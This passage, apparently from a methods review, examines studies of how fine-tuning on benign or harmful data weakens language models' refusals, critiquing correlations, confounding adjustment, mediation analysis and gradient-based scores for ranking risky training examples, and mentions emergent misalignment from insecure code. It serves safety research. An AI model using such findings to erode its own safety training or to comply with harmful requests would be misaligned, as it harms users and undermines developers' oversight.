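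| LAT-Harmful | 123 | 0.670 | 0.0162 | 42.5% |
| CB-Harmful | 374 | 0.636 | 0.0203 | 61.7% |

Length and variety still rank the datasets in exactly opposite orders when the cybersecurity set is added to the other five. Their rank correlations with ASR must therefore be equal in size and opposite in sign, whatever the ASRs are, which is why the published figures are 0.714 and −0.714. Researchers cannot tell from these rankings whether length or variety matters.

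The two harmful datasets also have the longest answers, and they account for the whole correlation between answer length and ASR. Without them, the correlation is −0.11. Pandey and colleagues repeated the PEZ attack on two other models, and the same calculation gives −0.32 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.32 for Falcon 7B. The four remaining datasets therefore give no clear evidence that length affects ASR, but they are too few to show that length is harmless. Even two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly, in the same or reverse order, one time in 12.

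Comparing LAT-Harmful with the cybersecurity set is more informative than the overall correlation. LAT-Harmful's answers are only 17% longer, but the ASR is almost twice as high (42.5% against 21.7%). Harmful content is a much more plausible explanation for this than 18 extra tokens. CB-Harmful did more damage than LAT-Harmful and its answers are three times as long, so length might add to the damage when the content is already harmful, but these two sets come from different sources and may differ in many other ways.

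In the first version of the study, Pandey and colleagues tried to test the correlations by changing the data. For each of the six features, they removed the fifth of the examples that looked most harmful by that feature and trained again. With the cybersecurity data, all six edits lowered the ASR under the PEZ attack from 22.5% to 21.25%, a difference of one request out of 80. With CB-Harmful, removing examples by answer length lowered the ASR from 58.75% to 53.75%, and removing them by prompt sentiment lowered it to 50%. Even the larger of these drops is about one standard error. The researchers also did not remove a random fifth for comparison, so it's impossible to say whether the choice of examples made any difference.

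### Similarity to the safety training data

A feature can also describe how a dataset relates to the model's earlier training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning does more damage when the new data resembles the data used to teach the model to refuse. A model that learned to refuse from a narrow set of examples might lose that behaviour when it is fine-tuned on similar ones. If so, the same dataset could be risky for one model and fairly safe for another.

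Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves. They started from base models, which have had no safety training, and trained them on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of harmful requests, chosen from a pool of 7,774. For each later fine-tuning task, they ranked the refusals by their similarity to the task's examples, measured as the cosine similarity between a model's internal vectors for the two texts. They gave one copy of the model the most similar refusals, another the least similar and a third a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 refusals per copy. They then fine-tuned all the copies on the same task.

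The four tasks were the whole of Alpaca, the SAMSum chat summaries, 100 list-style examples from Alpaca and 100 explicitly harmful examples. A moderation model judged the replies to a set of harmful requests. Across four base models, two amounts of safety data and the four tasks, the copies with the most similar refusals were more harmful than those with the least similar in 31 of 32 comparisons. For Llama-2-13B on SAMSum, with 5,000 refusals, 80.33% of replies were judged harmful with the most similar refusals and 70.00% with the least similar.

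The direction of the difference is consistent, but many of these models already differed before training on the task. The next table gives the harmfulness of the "most similar" copies minus that of the "least similar" copies, averaged over the four tasks from the published results.

| Base model | 5,000 refusals: before → after | 1,000 refusals: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 → 2.1 points | 0.3 → 3.1 points |
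| Llama-2-13B | 6.3 → 5.5 points | 5.3 → 8.4 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.0 → 6.8 points | 2.0 → 13.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.3 → 6.4 points | 7.0 → 2.8 points |

The gap averaged 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 points after it. Most of the final difference could therefore come from the similar refusals providing worse safety training to begin with, rather than from their effect wearing off more easily. Llama-2-7B provides the cleanest test because its copies started almost equal, and similarity made a difference of only 2 or 3 points there. Hsiung and colleagues report a single result for each comparison, with no measure of the variation between seeds.

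The amount of safety data had a much larger effect in that model. Increasing the number of random refusals from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced harmfulness after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 56.33% to 41.33%.

Hsiung and colleagues also examined similarity within the fine-tuning data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list-style questions. This damaged safety more than fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data, a selection method introduced by He and colleagues. Hsiung's group attributes the difference to how alike the clustered examples were. However, the list format could also explain it, and separating the two explanations would require testing an equally uniform cluster in another format.

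### The same examples in nine languages

Researchers can vary a dataset's language while keeping its content nearly constant. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language version, using three seeds. Including the original models and some variations in settings, they had 357 models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench in both English and the language of the training data.

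Translation removes most differences in topic and tone, which makes these datasets far easier to compare than Alpaca and a set of legal texts. The datasets still differ, because translation quality varies and the same sentence usually takes more tokens in Hindi than in English.

The table shows how often three of the smallest models complied with the unsafe requests in English.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
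|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The Hindi data raised compliance by 47 points in one model and lowered it by 47 points in another, Qwen3-0.6B. The drop probably doesn't mean that Qwen3-0.6B became safer, because it also answered fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general abilities were breaking down.

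The language of the test also mattered. After training on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often in English but less often in Hindi, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. In the larger Gemma-3-4B, English data had almost no effect on compliance in English, while Portuguese data made it comply with about four times as many requests in Portuguese. A developer who trained and tested only in English would have missed these differences.

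Even the ranking of the languages depended on the training settings. When the researchers reduced the strength of the LoRA updates to a quarter, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1% of the English requests after training on English data and 36.8% after training on Portuguese data, so English data was now more damaging.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the training language depends on how much text exists in it online, which they rated from 0 to 5. For each model, they correlated this rating with the change in compliance, correctly averaging over seeds so that each language counted once. Two of the 12 correlations were significant before correction for multiple tests: 0.70 for Gemma-3-1B (p = 0.035) and 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B (p = 0.005). In both models, compliance in the language of the training data rose more for languages with more online text. Neither result meets the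 threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for 12 tests would set.

Translation quality is also a possible confounder. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, against 2% or less for every other language, and Irish has the least online text of the nine. To judge replies in other languages, the researchers translated them back into English. This step preserved the meaning of only 74% of sampled replies in Irish and Tagalog, compared with at least 91% in the others. Both significant correlations come from tests that needed this step. Poor translation could make a harmful reply look harmless, so some of the apparent effect of the amount of online text may be measurement error.

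Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested how much of such a change is real. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean replies to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards. The researchers detected no change in English. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read replies from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. All three found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's.

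The classifier also flagged 5.5 points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean replies to harmless requests, so it may have reacted partly to a change in writing style. This kind of error is a serious problem for a screen, because a data feature that changes the model's style could correlate with measured harm even if it has no effect on real harm.

Nikkumbh and colleagues then removed the Korean examples and trained on English and Chinese alone. The classifier still flagged about 18% of the Korean replies. Screening the training data by each language's share would therefore have missed the damage in Korean.

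### What a screen can establish

A screen is a quick way to find ideas to test, especially when the fine-tuned models already exist. Measuring the length or toxicity of another dataset takes minutes, whereas a controlled experiment on each feature needs new data and several training runs. The results of Pandey and colleagues make answer length and harmful content reasonable candidates for such experiments, though the evidence for length is no stronger than the evidence for variety of vocabulary.

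Screens can also rule out large effects. The cybersecurity answers are more than twice as long as the legal ones, but 52 of the 240 attacks succeeded against each model. If doubling the length of harmless answers raised ASR by 20 points under this training procedure, the difference should have been visible. The comparison could easily have missed an effect of a few points, and some other difference between the two datasets could have cancelled out even a large one. The result also applies only to very light training, which did little damage with any harmless dataset.

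To detect smaller effects, researchers need many more datasets. For a true correlation of ρ, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires about

*n* = 3 + 1.06 (1.96 + 0.84)² / artanh(ρ)²

datasets. This gives 14 datasets for a correlation of 0.7 and about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. If the researchers test 13 features and correct for it, the second figure rises to about 50. Scoring individual examples, as *DataShield* (2026) does, avoids the need for so many datasets but answers a different question.

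Adding more datasets helps separate the features only if some of them break the usual combinations, such as harmful requests with one-sentence answers, or long harmless answers with a varied vocabulary.

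## Statistical adjustment for confounding

Datasets that separate features which usually occur together are hard to find, so researchers often try to isolate each feature's effect statistically. For example, they compare datasets that are equally harmful but differ in answer length, or estimate what such a comparison would have shown.

Suppose a team fine-tunes eight copies of a model, each on a different dataset. Four datasets have long answers and four have short ones. Three of the long-answer datasets and one of the short-answer datasets contain harmful content. Harmful content adds 20 points to the ASR and length adds nothing, but the team doesn't know this.

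| | Harmful datasets | Harmless datasets | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 3, each with an ASR of 40% | 1, with an ASR of 20% | 35% |
| Short answers | 1, with an ASR of 40% | 3, each with an ASR of 20% | 25% |

The long datasets look worse by 10 points. Four standard methods can correct this.

*Stratification* compares long and short datasets within each level of the confounder, then averages the differences according to the size of each group:

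effect = Σ_c P(*C* = *c*) × [mean ASR of long datasets with *C* = *c* − mean ASR of short datasets with *C* = *c*]

Here *C* is harmfulness. The result is ½(40 − 40) + ½(20 − 20) = 0, which is correct.

*Regression adjustment* fits an equation such as ASR = *a* + *b*·long + *c*·harmful to all eight results. The best fit is *a* = 20, *b* = 0 and *c* = 20. If the team leaves harmfulness out, the coefficient for length rises from 0 to 10 points, which is the raw gap. This increase equals *c* times the difference in the share of harmful datasets between the long and short datasets, or 20 × (0.75 − 0.25).

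*Matching* pairs each long dataset with a short one that is equally harmful. The average difference in ASR is again 0, but the three long harmful datasets must all be paired with the only short harmful one. If an unlucky seed gave the model trained on that short dataset an ASR of 50%, matching would make long answers appear to lower the ASR by 7.5 points.

*Inverse-probability weighting* keeps every dataset but gives more weight to unusual combinations of length and harmfulness. Each weight is 1 divided by the probability of the dataset's length given its harmfulness. Three-quarters of the harmful datasets are long, so each of those gets a weight of 4/3, while the short harmful one gets 4. After weighting, harmful datasets make up half of both the long and short groups, and both groups average 30%.

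### What the methods assume

All four methods work here because the team recorded which datasets were harmful, the only confounder that mattered. Without that record, none of the methods would have removed the false 10-point gap.

Regression also needs an equation that matches how the variables affect the outcome. If length added 10 points to harmful datasets and nothing to harmless ones, the equation above would estimate the effect of length as 5 points, which is wrong for every dataset. Matching needs closely similar datasets to compare, and weighting needs accurate probabilities. With only eight datasets, these probabilities are rough estimates, since reclassifying one long harmful dataset as short would change the share of harmful datasets that are long from 3/4 to 1/2.

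Every method also needs overlap. Suppose all four long datasets are harmful and all four short ones are harmless, so the averages are 40% and 20%. Stratification then has nothing to compare within either group, no dataset has a match, and weighting requires division by zero. Regression can show only that *b* + *c* = 20. Some software drops one of the two features and attributes all 20 points to the other. A regression that penalises large coefficients gives each about 10. The data don't determine either split, and no other form of adjustment can separate the two features.

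Researchers can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a matched comparison. A common measure is Rosenbaum's Γ, the factor by which such a confounder could change the odds that a given member of a pair is the one with the feature. If the long dataset has the higher ASR in all five of five matched pairs, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.03, but a confounder with Γ = 1.22 could raise it above 0.05. With 20 such pairs, Γ would have to be about 6.2. *RAW* (2026), which uses matching to study how a refusal affects whether users continue a conversation, likewise cautions that when significance disappears at a Γ barely above 1, the usual reason is too few informative pairs. Comparisons of fine-tuning datasets will nearly always have this problem.

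### Text features as causes

Many studies use text to adjust for confounding when the cause of interest lies outside the text. Feder and colleagues survey this work in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Adjustment is harder with fine-tuning data, because the same text contains both the feature of interest and its confounders. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (2025), Tierney, Katta and colleagues give the example of angry reviews, which tend to use profane language.

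Researchers cannot change such a feature directly. To make an answer longer, they have to write a different answer, which may differ in other ways too. Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* calls these features latent treatments and shows that they remain confounded even in a randomised experiment. In one of the paper's invented examples, researchers show voters randomly chosen campaign advertisements to find out whether negative ones reduce turnout. Negative advertisements lower turnout by 5 or 11 points, depending on whether they focus on policy, and by 8 points on average. Randomisation makes the groups of voters comparable, but negative advertisements still differ from the others in how often they focus on policy, which itself affects turnout. A simple comparison therefore gives an effect of 10.7 points.

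In the same way, randomly assigning datasets to copies of a model would not separate the effect of length from that of harmfulness. Fong and Grimmer show that a simple comparison is valid if the other features are unrelated to the one of interest, or if those other features have no effect on the outcome. Neither condition plausibly holds for answer length in Pandey and colleagues' datasets, because harmful content clearly raised the ASR and the harmful answers were also the longest.

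This confounding is common even in carefully designed research. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and judged that some other feature of the text could have caused the result in 66% of them.

They also point out that studying text has an advantage, because every confounder of this kind is in the text and anyone who thinks of one can measure it. Fine-tuning researchers have a further advantage because they can keep the starting model and the training settings the same. However, they usually lack enough datasets to adjust for everything they can measure.

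Fong and Grimmer therefore recommend prioritizing features that are common and likely to affect the outcome. They also advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature under study, such as the negative tone of a negative advertisement.

Researchers can avoid some of this by generating or rewriting the texts themselves, but *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) warns that editing one feature can also change a text's topic and meaning. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) generate texts with a language model, then use the model's internal representations of those texts to estimate the effect.

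### Errors in the measured features

Researchers usually measure features with word lists or classifiers, which make mistakes. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, show that mistakes in the feature of interest are fairly benign under certain conditions. The analyst must adjust for the confounding information in the text, the classifier must do better than chance, and the feature's effect must have the same sign in every kind of text. Errors then shrink the estimate towards zero but cannot reverse it. If the effect and the error rates are the same throughout,

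estimated effect = true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

where ε₀ is the share of texts labelled as having the feature that actually lack it, and ε₁ is the share labelled as lacking it that actually have it. With 10% errors of each kind, a true effect of 20 points would look like 16.

Pryzant and colleagues tested adjustment methods on real Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks, so they knew the true effect. In one setting, a positive review raised clicks by 9.9 points. When they identified positive reviews with a word list and adjusted only for product type, they estimated 6.7 points. With better labels and a language model to adjust for the text, they estimated 9.4. In a deliberately difficult setting, the true effect was −15.0, and adjusting for product type alone gave +6.3. Their full method gave +0.5, which is no longer a large effect in the wrong direction but still misses the true one.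 All the methods became unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.

Errors in measuring a confounder are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the team in the earlier example had many more datasets in the same proportions, and a classifier that correctly labelled 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Among datasets labelled harmful, 96% of the long ones would really be harmful but only 75% of the short ones. The gap would be the same size among datasets labelled harmless. After stratifying by these labels, long answers would still appear to raise the ASR by 4.3 points, so adjusting with a fairly good classifier would remove little more than half of the bias.

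Toxicity scores are a poor substitute for labeling individual examples as harmful, because harmful text, such as a polite, well-written guide to hacking, can contain few abusive words. Even the compliant answers in CB-Harmful have an average toxicity of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With real outcomes, nobody knows the true effect, so it is hard to tell whether an adjustment has helped. Pryzant and colleagues also studied complaints to a US consumer finance agency and estimated how much politeness raised the chance of a timely response. The estimate was 3.0 points with no adjustment and 10.3 points with their full method. They attribute the difference to confounding, but nobody can confirm from the data alone that the larger figure is closer to the truth.

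### Pandey and colleagues' mediation analysis

Pandey and colleagues followed their correlations with a causal mediation analysis. In their diagram, a dataset feature has an indirect effect on the ASR, through drift in the model's internal representations, and a direct effect that bypasses drift. They measured drift every 50 updates as

drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*h*_*t*, *h*_{*t*−50})

where *h*_*t* is the model's internal vector after *t* updates. For the ASR, they used the attack they had run at the same checkpoints.

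The table gives their estimates. The last column is a recalculation of the p-value for the total effect, treating each dataset as one observation.

| Feature | Indirect | Direct | Direct p | Total | Total p, published | Total p, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.047 | 0.02 |
| Prompt length | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.71 | −0.72 | 0.043 | 0.11 |
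| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.60 | 0.047 | 0.21 |
| Prompt variety | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.047 | 0.17 |
| Answer toxicity | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Answer variety | −0.89 | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.77 | 0.045 | 0.07 |

Prompt length is included instead of answer length, which tied for the strongest correlation in their earlier analysis. Prompt length's correlation with ASR was only −0.246 (p = 0.32).

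The estimate of 0.84 for answer toxicity has a p-value of 0.59, so it is no evidence of a direct effect. Pandey and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as a fairly clear link between harmful answers and successful attacks.

Averaging the published drift and ASR values over the ten checkpoints gives one pair of values per dataset. An ordinary regression on these six pairs, with all variables standardized, reproduces the published results for answer toxicity: a direct effect of 0.84 (p = 0.588) and an indirect effect of 0.10. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from about −3.6 to 5.3. Answer toxicity and drift have a correlation of 0.99 across the six datasets, which makes the standard error about seven times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. The regression therefore gives almost no information about how the total effect divides between the direct and indirect paths.

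The same calculation shows that two columns of published p-values don't test the effects they are listed with. For both answer toxicity and answer variety, the p-value for the total effect matches a joint test of the feature and drift. The p-value for the indirect effect matches a test of whether the feature predicts drift, which is only the first half of the path. This matters most for prompt toxicity, where Pandey and colleagues report a strong indirect effect of 0.82 (p = 0.0053). The second half of that path, from drift to ASR with prompt toxicity held fixed, has a p-value of roughly 0.25.

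The total effect is the correlation between a feature and the ASR across six datasets, with no adjustment for harmful content, length or any other feature. Only the two toxicity features have correlations that are significant at the 5% level.

A researcher can call these numbers causal only by assuming that nothing else affects more than one of the feature, drift and the ASR. Harmful content could plausibly affect all three, since it adds toxic words to the data, shifts the model's representations and weakens refusals. The regression also assumes that every relationship is linear and that drift has the same effect in every dataset. Six datasets are too few to test these assumptions. The regression already estimates three quantities from six observations, and adjusting for three more features would make it fit perfectly regardless of the true relationships.

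Datasets with more drift on average also have a higher ASR, but the two hardly move together across checkpoints within a training run, which is another reason for doubt. On CB-Harmful, drift fell from 0.0116 after 100 updates to 0.0001 after 500, while the ASR fell only from 71.25% to 68.75%. On Alpaca, drift rose ninefold between 50 and 500 updates, but the ASR was 65% at both points. Changes in representation could still be the mechanism. Drift over the 50 updates before each checkpoint measures how fast the model is changing, but a loss of refusals may depend on how far the model has moved from the original. That distance would be a better mediator.

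### Comparing only the refusals

Fine-tuning changes which requests a model refuses, as well as its internal representations. An analysis of refusals alone can therefore be biased, because it compares models on different requests.

This problem arises in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a study of why safety training wears off. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3-8B on several kinds of refusal. One copy learned stock refusals, another learned the replies of an existing chat model, and a third, trained with a method called NEST, learned longer replies that explain why the request is harmful. The NEST model looked the safest, but the judge might have rated its replies as safer only because they were longer.

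A length-controlled evaluation deals with this by regression. It estimates how the judge's scores depend on a reply's length and on which model wrote it, then predicts the scores the models would get if their replies were equally long. This method also needs the models' reply lengths to overlap, so it can't help much if one model's replies are all longer than the other's.

Zhang and colleagues instead compared length and harmfulness among refusals only. Of the 998 refusals, 96.3% received the safest score, 1 out of 5. The NEST refusals averaged 71 words and the stock refusals 17, but both had a mean harmfulness score of 1.09. Longer refusals had slightly higher harmfulness scores (correlation 0.21), so Zhang and colleagues found no sign that length lowered the scores.

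This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two models refused different sets of requests. The NEST model refused 352 of the 520, and the stock-refusal model refused 315. Suppose that a test has 50 blatant requests and 50 borderline ones, and that a judge scores refusals of blatant requests 1.0 and refusals of borderline ones 1.2, whatever their length. A model that gives short refusals to only the blatant requests gets a mean of 1.0. A model that gives long refusals to everything gets 1.1, so length seems to raise the score although it has no effect. If the judge were instead biased towards long refusals, and scored long refusals of borderline requests 1.0, both means would be 1.0 and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

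Zhang and colleagues avoided this bias in another test, which measured how often each model gave usable harmful detail. They counted such answers as a share of all 520 requests, explaining that models with different refusal rates answer different sets of requests. The last column of the next table uses their counts to show what the rates would have been as a share of answered requests only.

| Safety training | Requests refused | Usable detail, share of all requests | Usable detail, share of answered requests |
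|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | 27.5% | 48% |
| Stock refusals | 315 | 23.5% | 60% |
| Chat model's replies | 331 | 21.9% | 60% |
| NEST | 352 | 20.8% | 64% |

Among answered requests only, the models' safety ranking reverses completely, and the model with no safety training looks the safest. It gave usable detail in response to more requests than any other model, but it also gave many more answers without usable detail. The share of all requests that received usable detail is the right measure of the total effect of safety training, because it doesn't depend on which requests the model refused.

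Zhang and colleagues also paired each request with a short refusal and with a padded one that added words but no content. The judge gave both the safest possible score. Changing length directly avoids the selection problem, but padding couldn't have improved the short refusals' scores. A better test would pad answers that give some harmful detail and check whether their scores fall.

Studies of dataset features can have the same problem if they compare toxicity only among compliant replies, or exclude fine-tuned models whose general ability has collapsed. In both cases, the feature under study may affect which replies or models remain in the analysis.

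### Correcting a score for length

Researchers can also adjust the scores of individual training examples for confounding. Some researchers select training answers by the average log probability that a model assigns to their tokens, as a measure of how natural each answer is for the model. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 20 worked solutions to each of 800 maths problems and found that this score favoured solutions with long steps. The first token of a step is usually hard to predict, and it lowers the average less in a long step because it makes up a smaller share of the tokens.

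Let *Z* be the share of tokens that come first in a step, *f* their average log probability and *r* the average for the rest. The score *s* is then exactly

*s* = *Z*·*f* + (1 − *Z*)·*r*

Suppose two solutions both have *f* = −5 and *r* = −0.4. The first has steps of 10 tokens, so *Z* = 0.1 and its score is −0.86. The second has steps of 50 tokens, so *Z* = 0.02 and its score is −0.49. The second solution ranks higher even though each kind of token is equally natural to the model in both solutions.

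Wang, Miao and colleagues propose two corrections. The simpler one drops the first tokens and uses *r*, which gives −0.4 for both solutions. The other is a regression of *s* on *f*, *r* and *Z*. They call *Z* a confounder, estimate its coefficient γ and use *s* − γ*Z* as the new score. Substituting the formula for *s* gives

*s* − γ*Z* = *r* + *Z*(*f* − *r* − γ)

If γ equals the gap *f* − *r*, which is −4.6 here, the second correction gives the same result as the first. If the gap varies between solutions, the second correction keeps some information about which solutions have unusually predictable first tokens.

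The score follows arithmetically from the other three quantities, so the regression doesn't identify a causal effect. An additive regression can only approximate this relation, because the relation multiplies *Z* by *f* and *r*. The problem is better described as a flaw in how the score is built than as confounding of the kind seen in the eight datasets above.

Both corrections also leave some of the preference for long steps, because the second and third tokens of a step can be hard to predict too. In one of the researchers' examples, dropping the first token raises an eight-token step's average from −2.15 to −1.51, which is still lower than the average of about −0.33 for a 67-token step after the same correction. Some of that difference might reflect real quality, but the formula can't measure how much.

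Wang, Miao and colleagues tested the corrected scores by using them to select solutions and training four models on those solutions. Average accuracy was about 6.3% higher with the first correction than with an earlier selection method, and about 9.1% higher with the second. This is good evidence that selecting with the corrected scores gives better maths data, whether or not the regression can be interpreted causally.

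## Ranking single examples by gradient or representation similarity

Researchers rarely have enough datasets for reliable comparisons, but a single dataset such as Alpaca contains tens of thousands of examples, and some of them probably damage safety more than others. Training a separate model on each example would take far too much compute, and one example would hardly change the model anyway. Researchers instead score every example and rank them. They test the ranking by fine-tuning on examples from the top and bottom, or by training on the dataset with the top examples removed.

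### The first-order score

Several of these scores start from the same approximation. Write ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the model's loss on example *z*, and *g*(*z*) for the gradient of that loss, a vector that shows how the loss would change with each weight. One step of gradient descent on *z*, with learning rate *η*, moves the weights from *θ* to

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η* *g*(*z*)

Now take a second example *z*′, such as a harmful request with a compliant answer. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss on *z*′:

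ℓ(*z*′; *θ*′) ≈ ℓ(*z*′; *θ*) + *g*(*z*′) · (*θ*′ − *θ*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

ℓ(*z*′; *θ*) − ℓ(*z*′; *θ*′) ≈ *η* *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′)

Training on a harmless example *z* lowers the loss on a harmful example *z*′ by about the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. Since the loss is a negative log probability, a positive inner product means that training on *z* makes the harmful answer in *z*′ more probable.

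The formula describes one small step on one example, starting from the original weights. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on batches of examples, and the gradients change along the way. He et al., who applied the formula to safety, computed gradients only at the start of training. They also point out that a lower loss on harmful answers isn't quite the same as a higher ASR. Unlike these simpler scores, influence functions correct for the curvature of the loss.

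The similarities are very small. On a scale from −1 to 1, He and colleagues found average similarities to harmful gradients of 0.05 for list-style examples, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. All these gradients are nearly perpendicular to the harmful ones, so the ranking depends on slight differences in direction.

### Harmful and safe anchors

He and colleagues ranked benign examples by how similar their gradients were to an anchor, the average gradient of ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to this anchor and, separately, on the 100 least similar. The least similar examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the most similar ones, although the ranking method would have expected them to be the safest.

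The researchers then added a second anchor, made from the same ten requests with safe answers, and ranked the examples by

*g*(*z*) · *g*_harm − *g*(*z*) · *g*_safe

| Dataset | Anchors | ASR, highest-ranked 100 | ASR, lowest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

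Random examples gave 13.0% on Alpaca and 8.2% on Dolly. With both anchors, the ranking worked well on Alpaca but less well on Dolly. Even the lowest-ranked Dolly examples did somewhat more damage than random ones, although the runs varied a lot.

He and colleagues suspect that a confounding factor distorted the single-anchor ranking, but they don't identify it. The first-order formula suggests an explanation. Leaving out the learning rate, *g*(*z*) · *g*_harm estimates how much a step on *z* raises the log probability of the harmful answers, and *g*(*z*) · *g*_safe does the same for the safe ones. Refusal depends on which kind of answer gains more. Suppose that one example raises the log probabilities of harmful answers and refusals by 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, while another lowers them by 0.1 and 0.5. The harmful anchor alone ranks the first example higher. But the first example shifts the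 balance towards refusal by 0.1, and the second shifts it towards compliance by 0.4, so the second should rank higher, as it does when the safe anchor is subtracted.

He et al. also tried a score that takes less compute, which compares the model's hidden state at the end of each answer with its hidden states for harmful examples. It worked very well on Alpaca, but on GSM8K it ranked the examples backwards. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples it ranked riskiest gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 it ranked safest. With gradients and both anchors, the rates were 53.4% for the riskiest and 19.4% for the safest. The failure isn't very surprising, because two texts with similar hidden states can have different effects when a model trains on them. The lack of a safe anchor may also have contributed.

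### Later scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, developed a score called LARF, which uses hidden states but adds the safe anchor. They first look for the layer of the model that most affects refusals. They scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20%, then count how many harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. At the most sensitive layer, they average the hidden states for unsafe answers and for refusals of the same requests. An example with hidden state *r* gets the score

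cos(*r*, *r*_unsafe) − cos(*r*, *r*_safe)

Without the safe anchor, the highest-ranked examples did less damage and the lowest-ranked ones did more. He and colleagues found the same weakness when they ranked examples by gradient similarity.

*DataShield* instead measures how much more compliant a training answer is than the answer the model would have given by itself. The researchers take the average hidden state for compliant answers to harmful requests and subtract the average for refusals, which gives a "compliance direction" *v*. The score is

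(*h*(*y*′) − *h*(*y*)) · *v*

where *y*′ is the answer in the dataset, *y* is the model's own answer, and *h* is the average hidden state over an answer. Generating an answer to every prompt would take a long time, so they approximate *h*(*y*) by the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

Both methods depend on choosing one layer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, all of whom also worked on *DataShield*, later pointed out in *DataRx* (2026) that the best layer varies between models and with the measure used to find it. Their newer method, which selects safety examples to add to a dataset, averages over all layers.

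A different method, also called *DataShield*, combines hidden states from three models to produce scores that also work for other models. Removing the highest-scoring Alpaca examples before fine-tuning cut Phi-3-medium's ASR from 62.0% to 17.2%, while random removal cut it only to 59.1%. Phi-3 was not one of the three models used for scoring, so the risk of an example doesn't depend entirely on the model.

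SQSD, a score developed by Wang and colleagues, compares changes in weights. They train one copy of the model on unsafe answers and another to prefer safe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction. For each training example, they compute the weight change from one gradient step and scale it to length 1 within each weight matrix. The score is how far this change points along the danger direction minus how far it points along the safety direction. By the same Taylor expansion as before, a change that points along the danger direction means that the example's answer is more probable under the unsafe copy than under the original model. A harmless answer can therefore get a high score if unsafe training happens to make it more likely.

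Reddy and colleagues designed SimpleLoRIF to compute gradient scores efficiently enough for very large datasets. They compute gradients only in the last four blocks of a small model and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. The score measures how similar an example's gradient is to the gradients of unsafe answers, and it doesn't use a safe anchor.

The first test of this method was on emergent misalignment. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. The replies came from models already misaligned by training on the insecure code. With gradients taken after that training, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. With gradients taken before it, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, not far from the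 50% expected by chance. In this test, the score could help trace the misalignment to training examples afterwards, but it could hardly have predicted it.

### Retraining on every part of the ranking

If a score measures risk, the ASR should fall steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, evenly spaced through each ranking. The table shows the ASR for two models trained on Dolly.

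| Model and score | Group 1 (riskiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
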